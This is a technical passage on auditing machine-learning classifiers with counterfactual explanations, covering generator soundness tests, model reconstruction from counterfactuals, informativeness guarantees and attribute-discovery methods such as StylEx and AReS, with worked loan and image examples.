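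Their results are compatible with Freiesleben's argument, because two algorithms can return the same input whether or not its new label is correct. But an auditor can't use either account to decide which counterfactuals to keep. If adding a pink tint to a photograph of a melanoma makes a classifier call it benign, the tinted photograph is misclassified and, if the change is small enough, counts as adversarial by Freiesleben's definition, yet it is also the evidence she wants. She needs to know whether the visible change caused the new decision. If a slight blur restores the original decision but leaves the visible change in place, fine detail in the pixels was probably responsible.

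Even changes that look meaningless can carry information about the classes. Earlier research found that a classifier trained on adversarial images with wrong labels can still learn to classify ordinary images correctly. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) extended this to plausible counterfactuals in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*. They altered photographs of waterbirds and landbirds to push a classifier towards a randomly chosen class, and labelled each picture with that class, so a picture's original content did not predict its label. They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with their true labels.

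| Training images | Accuracy on all test images | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, true labels | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial images (two versions) | 86.0–86.1% | 56.6–61.7% |
| Counterfactuals without a plausibility term | 88.6% | 63.0% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5% | 76.1% |

The worst group is the combination of bird and background on which a classifier does worst, typically waterbirds on land. The changes in the plausible counterfactuals evidently taught the new classifier about birds while making it less reliant on the background. This is useful for training but could mislead an audit. If the original classifier relied on the background and its plausible counterfactuals mostly left the background unchanged, an auditor who looked only at them would underestimate that reliance. Plausibility may not be the only reason for leaving the background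 unchanged, since the method also penalises the number of changed pixels, which makes it less likely to redraw a whole background.

### Testing the generator

When a generator makes the counterfactual, the investigator also needs to know what unrequested changes it makes. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives three tests from the mathematical properties of counterfactuals in causal models. It represents the generator as a function F(x, a, a′), which takes an image x with attributes a and returns a version with attributes a′.

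- **Composition:** ask for no change. The distance between x and F(x, a, a) should be zero. Repeating the request many times makes small distortions easier to see.
- **Reversibility:** change an attribute and then change it back. The result should match the original, provided that the edit is one that can be reversed.
- **Effectiveness:** use a separate program to read the attributes from the edited image. The intended attribute should have its new value and the others should be unchanged.

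Monteiro and colleagues' results on coloured handwritten digits show why these tests have to be read together. A program that returned every image unchanged scored perfectly on composition and reversibility, but when a new digit was requested, its output showed the right one only 10.5% of the time. A generator that ignored the original image drew the right digit 97% of the time but had a composition error of 19.0. When the same generator used the original image, its composition error was 6.0, though this rose to 17.4 after ten requests for no change.

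They also trained generators on digits whose colour depended on the digit, with some combinations missing. When used to change only the digit, one of these generators drew the right digit 97% of the time, but the colour was off by 10.7% of the colour scale, compared with 1.3% for a generator trained on randomly coloured digits. Giving 1% of the training digits random colours and resampling the data so that digit and colour were no longer correlated reduced the error to 2.3%.

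The program that reads the attributes can have the same weakness. If it learned to recognise digits partly by colour, it may accept an edit that changed the colour instead of the shape. Monteiro and colleagues' digit reader was 99.2% accurate when trained on randomly coloured digits and 90.7% accurate when trained on digits whose colour was correlated with the digit. This hardly affected how the generators ranked.

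*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter composition test that checks whether the order of edits matters. Changing a patient's apparent age and then the angle of the X-ray should give the same image as making the edits in the opposite order. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits the composition test altogether because composition is ill-defined for its guided diffusion models.

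These tests measure changes in the image, but an auditor is more interested in the classifier's score. She can also run the classifier on the unedited reconstruction, which is the image passed through the generator with no change requested. Suppose an X-ray scores 0.40, its unedited reconstruction 0.52 and the edited version 0.60. Of the 0.20 increase, 0.12 comes from passing the image through the generator and only 0.08 from the edit.

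### What experts and other classifiers can confirm

Researchers often ask specialists whether counterfactual images look real. Ilanchezian and colleagues showed six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers sets of three retinal photographs, one of them a counterfactual, for up to 20 seconds. The participants picked out the counterfactual 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the counterfactuals came from an older method that used no diffusion model, the ophthalmologists picked them out 90.4% of the time. The ophthalmologists also beat chance on cross-sectional scans of the retina, finding 66.7% of those altered to look healthy, possibly because the diffusion-based method filled in cavities without restoring the tissue's thickness.

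Five ophthalmologists then graded 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals as healthy or diseased. They agreed with the intended label for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the counterfactuals. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the researchers had chosen counterfactuals that most participants in the first test thought were real, and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

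A counterfactual can look realistic without showing which part of the image the classifier used. When Ilanchezian and colleagues guided the diffusion model with the ordinary disease classifier alone, the lesions it added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. Clear lesions appeared only when they added a second, robust classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks. Their final method follows the robust classifier's gradient but keeps it within a set angle of the ordinary classifier's. The convincing lesions therefore partly reflect what the robust classifier and the diffusion model had learned. The ordinary classifier does change its decision on the finished image, but a fainter change in the same image might have been enough. An investigator could test this by removing the visible lesions from the counterfactual and running the ordinary classifier again.

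To check whether other classifiers responded to their edits in the same way, Žigutytė and colleagues trained three more for microsatellite instability, each using features from a different large pathology network, and ran them on the edited tiles. All three classifiers' predictions moved in the intended direction as the edits grew stronger. In a separate test, four raters judged 41.7% of the synthetic tiles to be real.

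The agreement among the four classifiers makes it unlikely that the edits were adversarial patterns that worked only on the original. It does not show that all four used the same attribute, since an edited tile can differ in gland structure, immune cells and colour at once. The three additional classifiers were also trained on the same patients as the original. If one hospital's staining was correlated with instability in that group, all four could have learned the same shortcut. Many of the edited tiles changed colour in ways that suggested differences between hospitals, so the researchers separated stain from structure.

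A counterfactual can still be useful if other classifiers disagree with the audited one about it. If only the audited classifier relies on a watermark, an edit that adds one won't change the other classifiers' predictions, and the auditor will have found a fault specific to that model. Other classifiers can help establish that an edit carries general evidence for a class, but only experiments on the audited model can show what that model uses.

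### Models trained to mislead an audit

The checks so far assume that nobody designed the model to defeat them. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a dishonest developer could do so. In its example, an auditor tests a loan model for fairness by measuring the average distance between refused applicants and their counterfactuals, separately for men and women. If the two averages are similar, the model appears to treat the groups alike.

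Gradient searches, such as Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE, can get stuck before they find the nearest counterfactual. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by training models on which the search gives misleading results. When the search starts from an ordinary application, it ends at a distant counterfactual for both the favoured and the disfavoured group. After a small change to the application that the developer knows about, the same search finds a much closer counterfactual for the favoured group. In one example, the developer only had to change a man's age by half a year. On data about loans and violent crime, the hidden counterfactuals were 2 to 20 times closer than the ones an auditor would find, and the models were no less accurate than ordinarily trained ones.

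The misleading counterfactuals are valid but not minimal, and undoing their changes one at a time may not reveal the problem. Slack and colleagues found that adding random noise to the starting point, searching over fewer features and using simpler models all made the searches harder to manipulate. An auditor can also compare the results with those of a method that doesn't use gradients. For tree ensembles, an exact search removes this weakness.

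## How much of the decision boundary counterfactuals reveal

A valid counterfactual shows that the decision switches somewhere between the original input and the counterfactual. How much more an investigator can learn from it depends on what she already knows about the classifier. One well-chosen counterfactual gives her the entire decision boundary if she knows the model is linear, but if the model could be arbitrarily complicated, even a million ordinary counterfactuals wouldn't let her be certain how it will classify a new input.

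### The best case: a linear model

A linear model computes the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. Suppose that the decision switches at a score of 0. The shortest straight-line step to the boundary runs along w, because any part of a step at right angles to w adds length without changing the score. By the formula that Pawelczyk and colleagues compared with DeepFool, the nearest counterfactual is

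x′ = x − (f(x)/‖w‖²) w

For the loan applicant, f(x) is −0.4 and w is (0.04, 0.1), so ‖w‖² = 0.04² + 0.1² = 0.0116. The step is (0.4/0.0116) · (0.04, 0.1), or about (1.38, 3.45). She reaches the boundary with $1,380 more in income and $3,450 more in savings. These amounts are in the same ratio as the weights, 0.04 to 0.1, so an investigator who has never seen the weights can infer that a dollar of savings counts two and a half times as much as a dollar of income.

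She can also draw the whole boundary, because it passes through the counterfactual at right angles to the step. Here it is the line income + 2.5 · savings = 50. From it she can correctly predict that savings of 8 are enough with an income of 30, and savings of 4 with an income of 40. She cannot tell how large the weights are, because multiplying w and b by ten would make the predicted probabilities far more extreme without moving the boundary or the counterfactual. To find their size, she also needs the applicant's score.

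All this assumes straight-line distance. With the MAD-scaled sum from the section on tables, the nearest counterfactual changes only savings, so it gives the investigator one point on the boundary and an inequality between the two weights. If the MADs are 10 for income and 5 for savings, the weight on income can be at most half the weight on savings, because otherwise the nearest counterfactual would have changed income instead. She therefore has to know which distance the search minimised before she can infer anything from the proportions of a change.

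Part of this result carries over to curved boundaries. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the line from an input to its nearest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at a right angle. A ball growing around the input first touches the boundary at the nearest counterfactual. The ball and the boundary share a tangent plane there, and the ball's radius is perpendicular to that plane. Each nearest counterfactual therefore gives the boundary's position and slope at one point, but the slope of a curved boundary may be different a short distance away.

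### Locating the boundary by halving

An outside investigator without a counterfactual search can still use the halving method from the house-price example. Suppose the bank refuses the applicant with savings of $4,000 but would approve her with $20,000. The investigator tests $12,000, gets an approval, then tests $8,000, and so on.

Ten tests shrink the original $16,000 interval by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and locate the switch to within $16. Ten evenly spaced tests would leave gaps of about $1,450. For a linear model, she can repeat the procedure along the other features. Raising only the applicant's income gives a second boundary point, at $40,000, and the line through the two points is the same as the one from the nearest counterfactual. With 20 features, she would need 20 such points, or about 200 queries. If changing a feature never changes the decision, its weight is either zero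 or too small to matter over the range she tested.

Halving finds only one change in the decision, even if the line contains several. Suppose a bank's model approves savings between $8,000 and $10,000, refuses from there to $15,000, and approves everything above. A test at $12,000 gives a refusal, so the search moves to the upper half and settles on $15,000. The investigator misses the approvals between $8,000 and $10,000. She could find them by first testing many points along the line, but a narrower region could still fall between those points.

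### Rebuilding a model from its counterfactuals

With enough counterfactuals, an investigator can try to build a copy of the model, usually called a surrogate. Computer security researchers study this as an attack, because a customer could use it to steal a model that a company sells access to. An auditor can use the same method to get a copy to query without limit. Researchers measure success by fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the original give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

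Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, attacked neural networks trained on US census data about income, the COMPAS records of reoffending, and Taiwanese credit card data. They trained a surrogate on the network's decision and a DiCE counterfactual for each query. With 100 queries, the surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 89% on the income data, 87% to 89% on COMPAS and 97% on the credit card data. With 1,000 queries, it rose to about 94%, 93% and 98%. Knowing the network's architecture made little difference.

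Aïvodji and colleagues' comparison with a decision-only attack is less impressive than it looks. That attack reached 81% fidelity on the income data with 8,059 queries and 89% on the credit card data with 4,948, but its two surrogates matched the true labels only 76% and 78% of the time, about what a model would achieve by always predicting the more common outcome. The 81% and 89% are therefore better read as the fidelity anyone could get without learning much. By that standard, one of the results for counterfactuals is weak. When the team did not know what typical applicants looked like and sent random combinations of values, fidelity on the income data reached only 84% to 86% after 1,000 queries.

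Training on counterfactuals as if they were ordinary examples also misplaces the boundary. *DualCF* (2022) attributes this to queries that lie far from the boundary, and finds the problem worst when there are few queries. Suppose refused applicants have savings of about $4,000 and their counterfactuals have $8,000. Training tends to keep the boundary well away from the examples on both sides, so the surrogate might approve anyone with more than $6,000, including people the bank refuses. *DualCF* corrects this by asking for the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which lies just across the boundary, but a bank that explains only its refusals will not supply one.

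Dissanayake and Dutta's method needs counterfactuals only for refused applications. It gives each counterfactual a target score of 0.5 and penalises the surrogate only for scoring it lower. Once a counterfactual scores at least 0.5, it stops pushing the surrogate's boundary away, while the refused applications push the boundary towards it. The table shows the fidelity after 400 queries for surrogates with a similar architecture to the original. HELOC is a dataset of home equity credit records.

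| Data | Real test cases: ordinary training | Real test cases: new method | Random inputs: ordinary training | Random inputs: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Credit cards | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| HELOC | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

The result also depends on the kind of counterfactual. With 200 queries on HELOC, the new method reached 96% on real test cases with the nearest counterfactuals, 95% with DiCE, and only 82% with realistic counterfactuals from a generator. Most methods other than the nearest-point search often produced counterfactuals well inside the approval region, which give less information about where the boundary is. Realism may not be the cause of the lower score, since using the nearest real approved applicant as the counterfactual also gave 96%.

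### What the guarantees assume

Dissanayake and Dutta also derive how fast the error should fall. If the approval region is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, the tangent planes at the counterfactuals enclose it more and more tightly. With n nearest counterfactuals and d features, the expected error for large n shrinks at a rate of

n^(−2/(d−1))

Halving this bound takes twice as many queries with three features, 32 times as many with 11, and 1,024 times as many with 21.

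Neural networks rarely have convex approval regions, but many consist of flat pieces joined at edges. For these, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat inside each one. A single nearest counterfactual in a cell then settles the boundary there. If the boundary passes through k cells, and random queries have a probability of at least v of producing a counterfactual in any given one of them, the probability of recovering every piece with n queries is at least

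1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ

With k = 50 cells and v = 0.01, the guarantee is 10% after 400 queries and 99.8% after 1,000. Nobody knows k or v for the model under study. A single small pocket whose edge is the nearest boundary for very few inputs makes v tiny and the guarantee worthless, even if the surrogate agrees with the model almost everywhere else.

Tree ensembles can be copied exactly using counterfactuals. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an algorithm that starts with a box containing every possible input and requests the counterfactual nearest to its centre. If the box runs from 0 to 1 on two features, the centre is (0.5, 0.5). A counterfactual at (0.5, 0.4) shows that the model has a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature, so the algorithm cuts the box there and repeats the query inside each part. When a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it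 must get the same decision, so the algorithm stops dividing it.

The copy matches the original on every possible input, but in the worst case the number of queries grows with the product of the numbers of thresholds on each feature. By Khouna and colleagues' formula, three features with ten thresholds each can take 2,661 queries, and five such features can take 322,101. They prove that no other method that keeps dividing the space in this way has a better worst case.

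Their algorithm also needs a counterfactual search that is guaranteed to find the nearest point inside any box. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) finds that computing counterfactuals is hard in the worst case for ensembles and for most single models, the exceptions being decision trees, decision diagrams and monotonic classifiers. The exact solvers described earlier handled forests of 100 trees in seconds, but they need direct access to the trees, and an auditor with that access does not need to reconstruct them.

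### When a counterfactual rules nothing out

Günther and colleagues, in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation proves if we assume very little about the model. They start with a class of functions F that represents what the user already knows, such as "the model is a decision tree". When the user learns the score for her own input x₀, she can rule out every function that gives a different score, which leaves a set they call F_predict. The counterfactual then narrows this set to F_explain, the functions for which the counterfactual is also correct.

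They next draw a random sample S of other inputs and compare the patterns of scores that the two sets can produce on it. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

F_predict|S is the set of patterns that functions in F_predict can produce on the sample. The formula requires a nonzero chance that the counterfactual rules out at least one of these patterns. If it never does, the user learns nothing from the explanation about how the model treats other people.

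Their Theorem 8.1 applies this test to counterfactuals:

- A counterfactual that is valid but not guaranteed to be the nearest is uninformative if the model may be a tree of any depth, any continuous function or any differentiable function.
- The same counterfactual is informative if the tree has a limited depth. It is also informative if the function has a limited slope and the user learns the counterfactual's score.
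- A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest is informative even for the unrestricted classes.

The first part holds because these classes can fit any labels on a finite set of points. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that $14,000 in savings would get her approved. For any five other customers and any pattern of approvals and refusals among them, some very deep tree produces that pattern, refuses the applicant with her current savings, and approves her with $14,000. The counterfactual rules out functions that would refuse her at $14,000, but every pattern for the other five customers remains possible.

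Limiting the tree's depth removes this freedom. A tree of depth two has at most four leaves. Suppose that it tests only savings and refuses the applicant, who has $4,000. It could still approve someone with $3,000, refuse someone with $2,000 and approve someone with $1,000, using one leaf for each of the four people. A counterfactual showing that the applicant would be approved with $14,000 rules out this pattern, because the decision would then alternate across five points and the tree would need a fifth leaf.

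If the score's slope is limited, the score cannot fall to the threshold immediately. In the loan model, savings of $14,000 give a score of 0.6. If the bank guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.2 per $1,000 of straight-line distance, every application within $3,000 of the counterfactual is also approved. An applicant who did not know the score could not count on any margin, because the counterfactual might lie exactly on the boundary.

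When a counterfactual is the nearest one to an applicant, the model refuses every application closer to hers than the counterfactual is. For the loan applicant, that covers every application within about $3,710 of her own. But if the model could be any continuous function, she still can't be sure that an application slightly beyond the counterfactual would succeed.

The guarantee also has to cover every direction. Many programs look for the smallest change to a single feature, and Günther and colleagues show that even a perfect search of this kind is uninformative for complex models. It checks only inputs that differ from the original in one feature, and a randomly drawn person almost never does. The ten halvings above have the same limitation.

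### Why reconstruction works anyway

Günther and colleagues prove that the first part of the theorem holds for any finite number of counterfactuals, which remain uninformative for the unrestricted classes because a sufficiently flexible function can fit all of them and take any values elsewhere. Yet surrogates built from a few hundred counterfactuals agree with the original model on more than 90% of test cases.

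One reason is that the reconstructions rely on more assumptions. Khouna and colleagues assume a finite number of thresholds and a search that always finds the nearest point. Dissanayake and Dutta assume a boundary that is flat within small cells, and in practice they fit a small neural network, whose boundary tends to be fairly smooth between the examples. If the original classifier's boundary is about as smooth, the copy will be good.

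The other reason is that fidelity is a statement about probability. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 applications at random, keeps them out of the surrogate's training, and finds that the two models agree on 950. The models then very likely agree on between 93% and 97% of all applications of that kind, however complicated the original model is. Günther and colleagues' definition requires her to rule out some pattern with certainty, and she has not done so. They mention conclusions that hold only with high probability as future research.

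This statistical guarantee is enough for many claims about how a classifier usually behaves, but it does not extend to individual applicants. The 5% of cases where the surrogate and the classifier disagree could all fall in one small group, such as self-employed people over 60, and the surrogate would then be useless for studying how the classifier treats them. An auditor who cares about such a group has to sample and test it separately.

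The theorem's assumptions are extreme, since hardly any bank would use a function that changes its decision at arbitrary points. But the isolated pockets that Laugel and colleagues found near many inputs show that even ordinary random forests can behave erratically close to a counterfactual. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding bugs, and object mainly to relying on them where a mistake would be serious. "Informative" is also a low standard, since a guarantee that covers changes of up to one cent would meet it.

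### Stating where a counterfactual holds

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides a counterfactual should also provide an explanation card, which guarantees that the counterfactual holds within a stated region and describes that region in words the applicant can understand. They call a counterfactual stable if it lies inside a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, in which the model approves every application. They prove that a stable counterfactual is informative even if the model could be any continuous function.

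Their main example is a decision tree trained on German credit records. The tree refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual is to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. The card adds that this will work as long as she keeps more than 100 DM there and does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependents might alter the decision. According to the card, the tree also refuses similar applicants under 26.5 years old for the same reason, and the same change would help them.

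For a single tree, software can read this information directly from the model. The counterfactual falls in one leaf, and the tests on the path to that leaf define the approval box. To find the similar applicants, the software takes the box around the original application and keeps the part from which the suggested change leads into the approval box. The stated region can be smaller than the true one, because a neighbouring leaf may also lead to approval. A forest or a neural network has no single leaf to read, so the provider has to compute a safe region some other way.

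Cards can also correct an assumption about the direction of an effect. In a second example, a tree trained on census data predicts a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. The counterfactual is a master's degree and 32 hours. The card guarantees the new prediction only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's degree, although most people would assume that a doctorate could only help. Limits like this one, and the condition about the checking account, are good places for an auditor to look for strange associations.

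Günther and colleagues also show that knowing the direction alone is not enough. If the bank promised only that any savings above $14,000 would work, with every other feature exactly the same, the promise would cover a single line, and a randomly drawn customer would almost never be on it, so the region needs some width in every feature.

An outside auditor can't inspect the model's leaves, but she can test a box by sampling from it. If she draws 300 random applications from the box and the model approves all of them, she can be 95% confident that it refuses no more than about 1% of applications there.

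### Equally accurate models with different boundaries

Findings about a boundary apply only to the model being examined. Suppose that all of a bank's customers have savings equal to a fifth of their income. A second model that ignores savings, with log-odds of −2 + 0.06 · income, gives every customer the same score as the original loan model, so no test on the bank's records could distinguish the two. Yet for a customer with an income of $30,000 and savings of $6,000, the original model's nearest counterfactual adds about $690 to income and $1,720 to savings, while the second model's adds about $3,330 to income and nothing to savings.

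*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) measured differences of this kind in real classifiers. Many image and text classifiers consist of a large encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small head, which makes the decision from the embedding. The researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained the head several times from different random starting points. For each head, they ran the same search over embeddings and recorded how often it changed the decision within a set distance.

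The table shows the largest differences between heads trained on the same embeddings, in percentage points.

| Task and encoder | Difference in accuracy | Difference in search success |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | 0 | 33 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 1 | 10 |
| Handwritten digits, ViT | 1 | 22 |
| Chest X-rays, ViT | 0 | 6 |
| Film posters and plots, ViT and RoBERTa | 2 | 59 |

Replacing the encoder could have an even larger effect. On handwritten digits, the search's success rate differed by 65 points between two classifiers whose accuracy differed by one point. Gemou and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals are a brittle auditing tool, because retraining only the last layer can change which alternatives seem reachable.

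The experiment supports a narrower conclusion about what the classifiers had learned. The search altered embeddings, and an altered embedding may not correspond to any real image or review. The success rate measures how easily the decision changes, not which attribute changes it, so two heads could differ by 33 points and still rely on the same words. Part of the difference may also come from the search. Its steps are proportional to the head's weights, so a head with small weights may run out of steps before it reaches the boundary, even if that boundary is no farther away than another head's. However, Gemou and colleagues found that the models' rankings stayed similar when they allowed the search more steps.

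Despite these reservations, an auditor should not assume that her findings will hold after retraining, even if accuracy stays stable. To make a claim about the training data or method, she needs to train several models in the same way and check which findings recur.

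## From many counterfactuals to a list of associations

A claim such as "the bank's model favours people with savings" has to specify an attribute, a population of inputs, a direction and, ideally, a size. An investigator can measure the size as with CEBaB's restaurant reviews, by raising the attribute by a set amount in a random sample of the population and averaging the change in score. Many investigators start with an easier method and count how often each attribute changes in a collection of counterfactuals. This is a good way to find candidate attributes, but the counts can be very misleading about their importance. In the loan model with MADs of 10 and 5, every refused applicant's nearest counterfactual raises savings and leaves income unchanged, so the counts are 100% for savings and zero for income. Yet raising income by one MAD adds 0.4 to the log-odds, compared with 0.5 for savings.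 A larger sample would not fix this, because the search returns a change in savings alone for every refused applicant.

### Rules and shared directions for tables

Columns in a table already have names, so an investigator can directly ask which changes work for which people. Kaivalya Rawal and Himabindu Lakkaraju designed AReS (2020) to answer this question. It produces a short list of rules, each pairing a group with a change. For example, the rule for applicants under 30 might be to raise savings from below $5,000 to between $5,000 and $10,000. The algorithm builds candidate rules from combinations of values that are common in the data. It then selects a small set of rules that covers many refused applicants and reverses the decision for most of them with small changes. An auditor can also choose the groups, such as men and women, and compare their rules. Numerical columns must first be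 split into ranges, and the number of candidate rules grows quickly as the ranges get finer.

GLOBE-CE (2023), by Dan Ley, Saumitra Mishra and Daniele Magazzeni, avoids fixed amounts. It looks for a direction of change δ that works for as much of a group as possible, and lets each person go a different distance k along it:

x′ = x + kδ

The table applies this to three refused applicants in the loan model, with "more savings" as the direction. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

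| Applicant | Income | Savings | Log-odds | Extra savings needed (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 4 | −0.4 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 2 | −1.0 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 1 | −0.3 | 3 |

A rule that adds $5,000 to savings works for A and C but not for B, whereas the shared direction works for all three. The distances are also useful. If women needed a median of $8,000 more and men $4,000, the model would require a larger change for women, though perhaps only because the women in the data started with lower incomes.

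Newer methods mostly differ in how they form the groups. GLANCE (2024) groups people who have similar records and for whom similar changes work, then merges the groups until only a few changes remain. T-CREx (2024) fits decision trees to the model's behaviour and extracts rules from them, as well as higher-level rules that give the best change for each region.

These summaries were designed mainly to give advice, so they can omit attributes that are hard to change or that the software holds fixed, as single counterfactuals can. They usually describe only people who were refused, and the model may treat approved applicants differently. To see which of a rule's changes matter, an auditor can apply the rule to a fresh sample from the group, undo each change separately, and record the average drop in score.

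### How StylEx searches for attributes

An image has no columns, so the investigator must find the attributes before she can summarise them. StylEx's search tests the generator's style coordinates by their effect on the classifier. Lang and Cole-Lewis' team ran it on medical images in four steps:

1. **Discard coarse coordinates.** The generator had 5,952 coordinates. The team dropped the 2,048 in its first two layers, which tended to make crude and unrealistic changes.
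2. **Shift the rest.** Using 1,000 images, 500 from each class, they raised and lowered each coordinate by four times its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between images.
3. **Count large effects.** They kept a coordinate if it changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15 in enough images. "Enough" was usually about 10% of the images in both classes, or 20% in one.
4. **Check the direction.** If raising a coordinate makes one class more likely, lowering it should make the other class more likely. They dropped coordinates that failed this test, because such coordinates tended to produce images unlike any in the data.

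The team adjusted the percentage in step 3 by hand for each classifier, aiming for about ten attributes. The length of the final list is therefore partly their choice and is weak evidence of how many attributes a classifier uses.

The other settings also affect what gets onto the list. An attribute that changes the probability by 0.14 in every image fails step 3, while one that changes it by 0.16 in a quarter of images passes. The starting score matters too, because adding 0.7 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 67%, which counts as a large effect, but raises 95% only to 97%. The original search in *Explaining in Style* avoids this problem by measuring the change before the scores become probabilities. A large shift may also be a poor guide to the effect of ordinary variation. If a coordinate has a normal distribution, moving an average image up by four standard deviations gives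 it a value that only about one image in 30,000 exceeds.

The original search also ranks attributes differently. It picks the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images on which that coordinate had a large effect, and repeats with the remaining images. This gives a short list that accounts for many images. However, if two attributes affect the same images, the search evaluates the weaker one mainly on images where it has little effect, and may rank it far down the list.

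### Effects that depend on context

Both versions of the search work best for attributes that move the score in the same direction in most images. Suppose that one coordinate adds hair to the skin, and that hair lowers the predicted probability of melanoma by 0.2 in dermoscopic images and raises it by 0.2 in clinical photographs. In an even mix of the two, the average effect is zero. The original search would miss the coordinate because it ranks by the average. The medical version would count a large effect in every image, but would probably discard the coordinate because the direction is inconsistent.

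The direction check can also remove an association that is the same for all images. If a classifier were more likely to label an X-ray "abnormal" when it was very dark or very pale, then raising and lowering the exposure could both increase that probability, and exposure would fail the check. Before dropping such a coordinate, an investigator should plot the change in score for each image. If the images whose scores rise have something in common, she can run the search separately on them.

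Averages can also mislead her about a particular image. *Explaining in Style* shows a face that a classifier judged to be old, and the five attributes that most influenced that decision were not the ones with the largest average effects. In a photograph of a diseased leaf, changing any one of three attributes shifted the probability only slightly, but changing all three reversed the decision.

Despite these limits, searching for coordinates by their effect on the classifier is much better than searching for differences between the classes. *Explaining in Style* tested both approaches on standard generators trained without the classifier. For a person's apparent age, changing up to ten of the coordinates that differed most between the two labels reversed the decision in 16.9% of images. Changing up to ten of the coordinates with the largest effects on the classifier's output reversed it in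 93.0%. Most of the visible differences between "young" and "old" faces evidently had little influence on this classifier.

### Putting a name to a coordinate

The search returns a numbered coordinate, and people have to work out what it changes. *Explaining in Style* tested whether they could. Participants watched animations of two attributes changing, then matched another animation to one of them. They were correct 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. Other participants described what they saw in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier. For all but one of the attributes tested, the descriptions had at least one word in common.

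If people describe an edit with the same word, they noticed the same change, but the classifier may be responding to something less noticeable in that edit. A coordinate that adds glasses might also darken the area around the eyes. One way to check is to add glasses with ordinary image-editing software and see whether the classifier's output changes in the same way.

Naming attributes is harder in medicine. Lang and Cole-Lewis' team found that experts could see some changes clearly in an animation but could not describe or explain them. Across eight classifiers, 42 attributes passed the automatic filters, but the panel examined only 15 in detail because its time was limited. An expert had chosen these 15 partly because they were clear and physiologically plausible. That makes sense when looking for new signs of disease, but an auditor should be wary of it because a shortcut may be physiologically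 implausible.

### Using other classifiers to describe the change

In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) use other classifiers instead of human describers. They make a counterfactual for a base classifier and feed it to classifiers for other attributes. If a counterfactual that lowers the score for "pointy nose" also lowers the score for "arched eyebrows", the two classifiers may rely on some of the same features.

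To make the counterfactual, an autoencoder compresses a photograph into a code z and reconstructs it. The software then moves the code in the direction that lowers the base classifier's score f_b:

z′ = z − λ · ∂f_b/∂z

It increases λ until the score has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. If x is the reconstructed photograph, x′ is the counterfactual and f₁ is another classifier, the relative change is

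[f₁(x′) − f₁(x)] / [f_b(x′) − f_b(x)]

A relative change of 1 means both scores changed by the same amount, 0 means the second score did not change, and a negative value means they moved in opposite directions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this measure to a correlation because a correlation ignores the size of the change. Suppose the base score falls by 0.6 and the second score falls in step, but by only 0.005. The correlation could be perfect, but the relative change is 0.008.

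Cohen and colleagues applied the method to classifiers for 40 facial attributes, using 400 images for each. Some results were unsurprising, such as "smiling" changing together with "mouth slightly open" and "high cheekbones". The results were more interesting where relative change did not match the correlations in the training data. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in both the labels and the classifiers' predictions, but their relative change was low, so they conclude that the classifier did not use the correlation. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated in the labels but had a high relative change, which they attribute to a relationship that the classifier introduced.

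The evidence does not fully support the second conclusion. A high relative change shows that one edit moved both scores, but not that the smile affected the "pointy nose" score, because the autoencoder might alter the mouth whenever it alters the nose. These 40 classifiers also shared a single network except for their final layers, so features that one used were readily available to the others. An investigator could find out whether the smile affects the "pointy nose" score by changing only the smile and running the nose classifier again.

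Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a classifier with a known fault, which they built by adding 0.3 times the "arched eyebrows" score to the "smiling" score. They then made a counterfactual for this combined classifier. In their example photograph, the relative change for eyebrows was 0.01 with the original smile classifier and 0.97 with the combined one, and the eyebrows visibly changed. The method found the added dependence, but this was an easy test because the eyebrow classifier was itself part of the faulty one. Relative change is also not an effect size. The eyebrow score fell by nearly as much as the combined score, but its weight was only 0.3, so it accounted for about 0.3 × 0.97, or 29%, of the fall.

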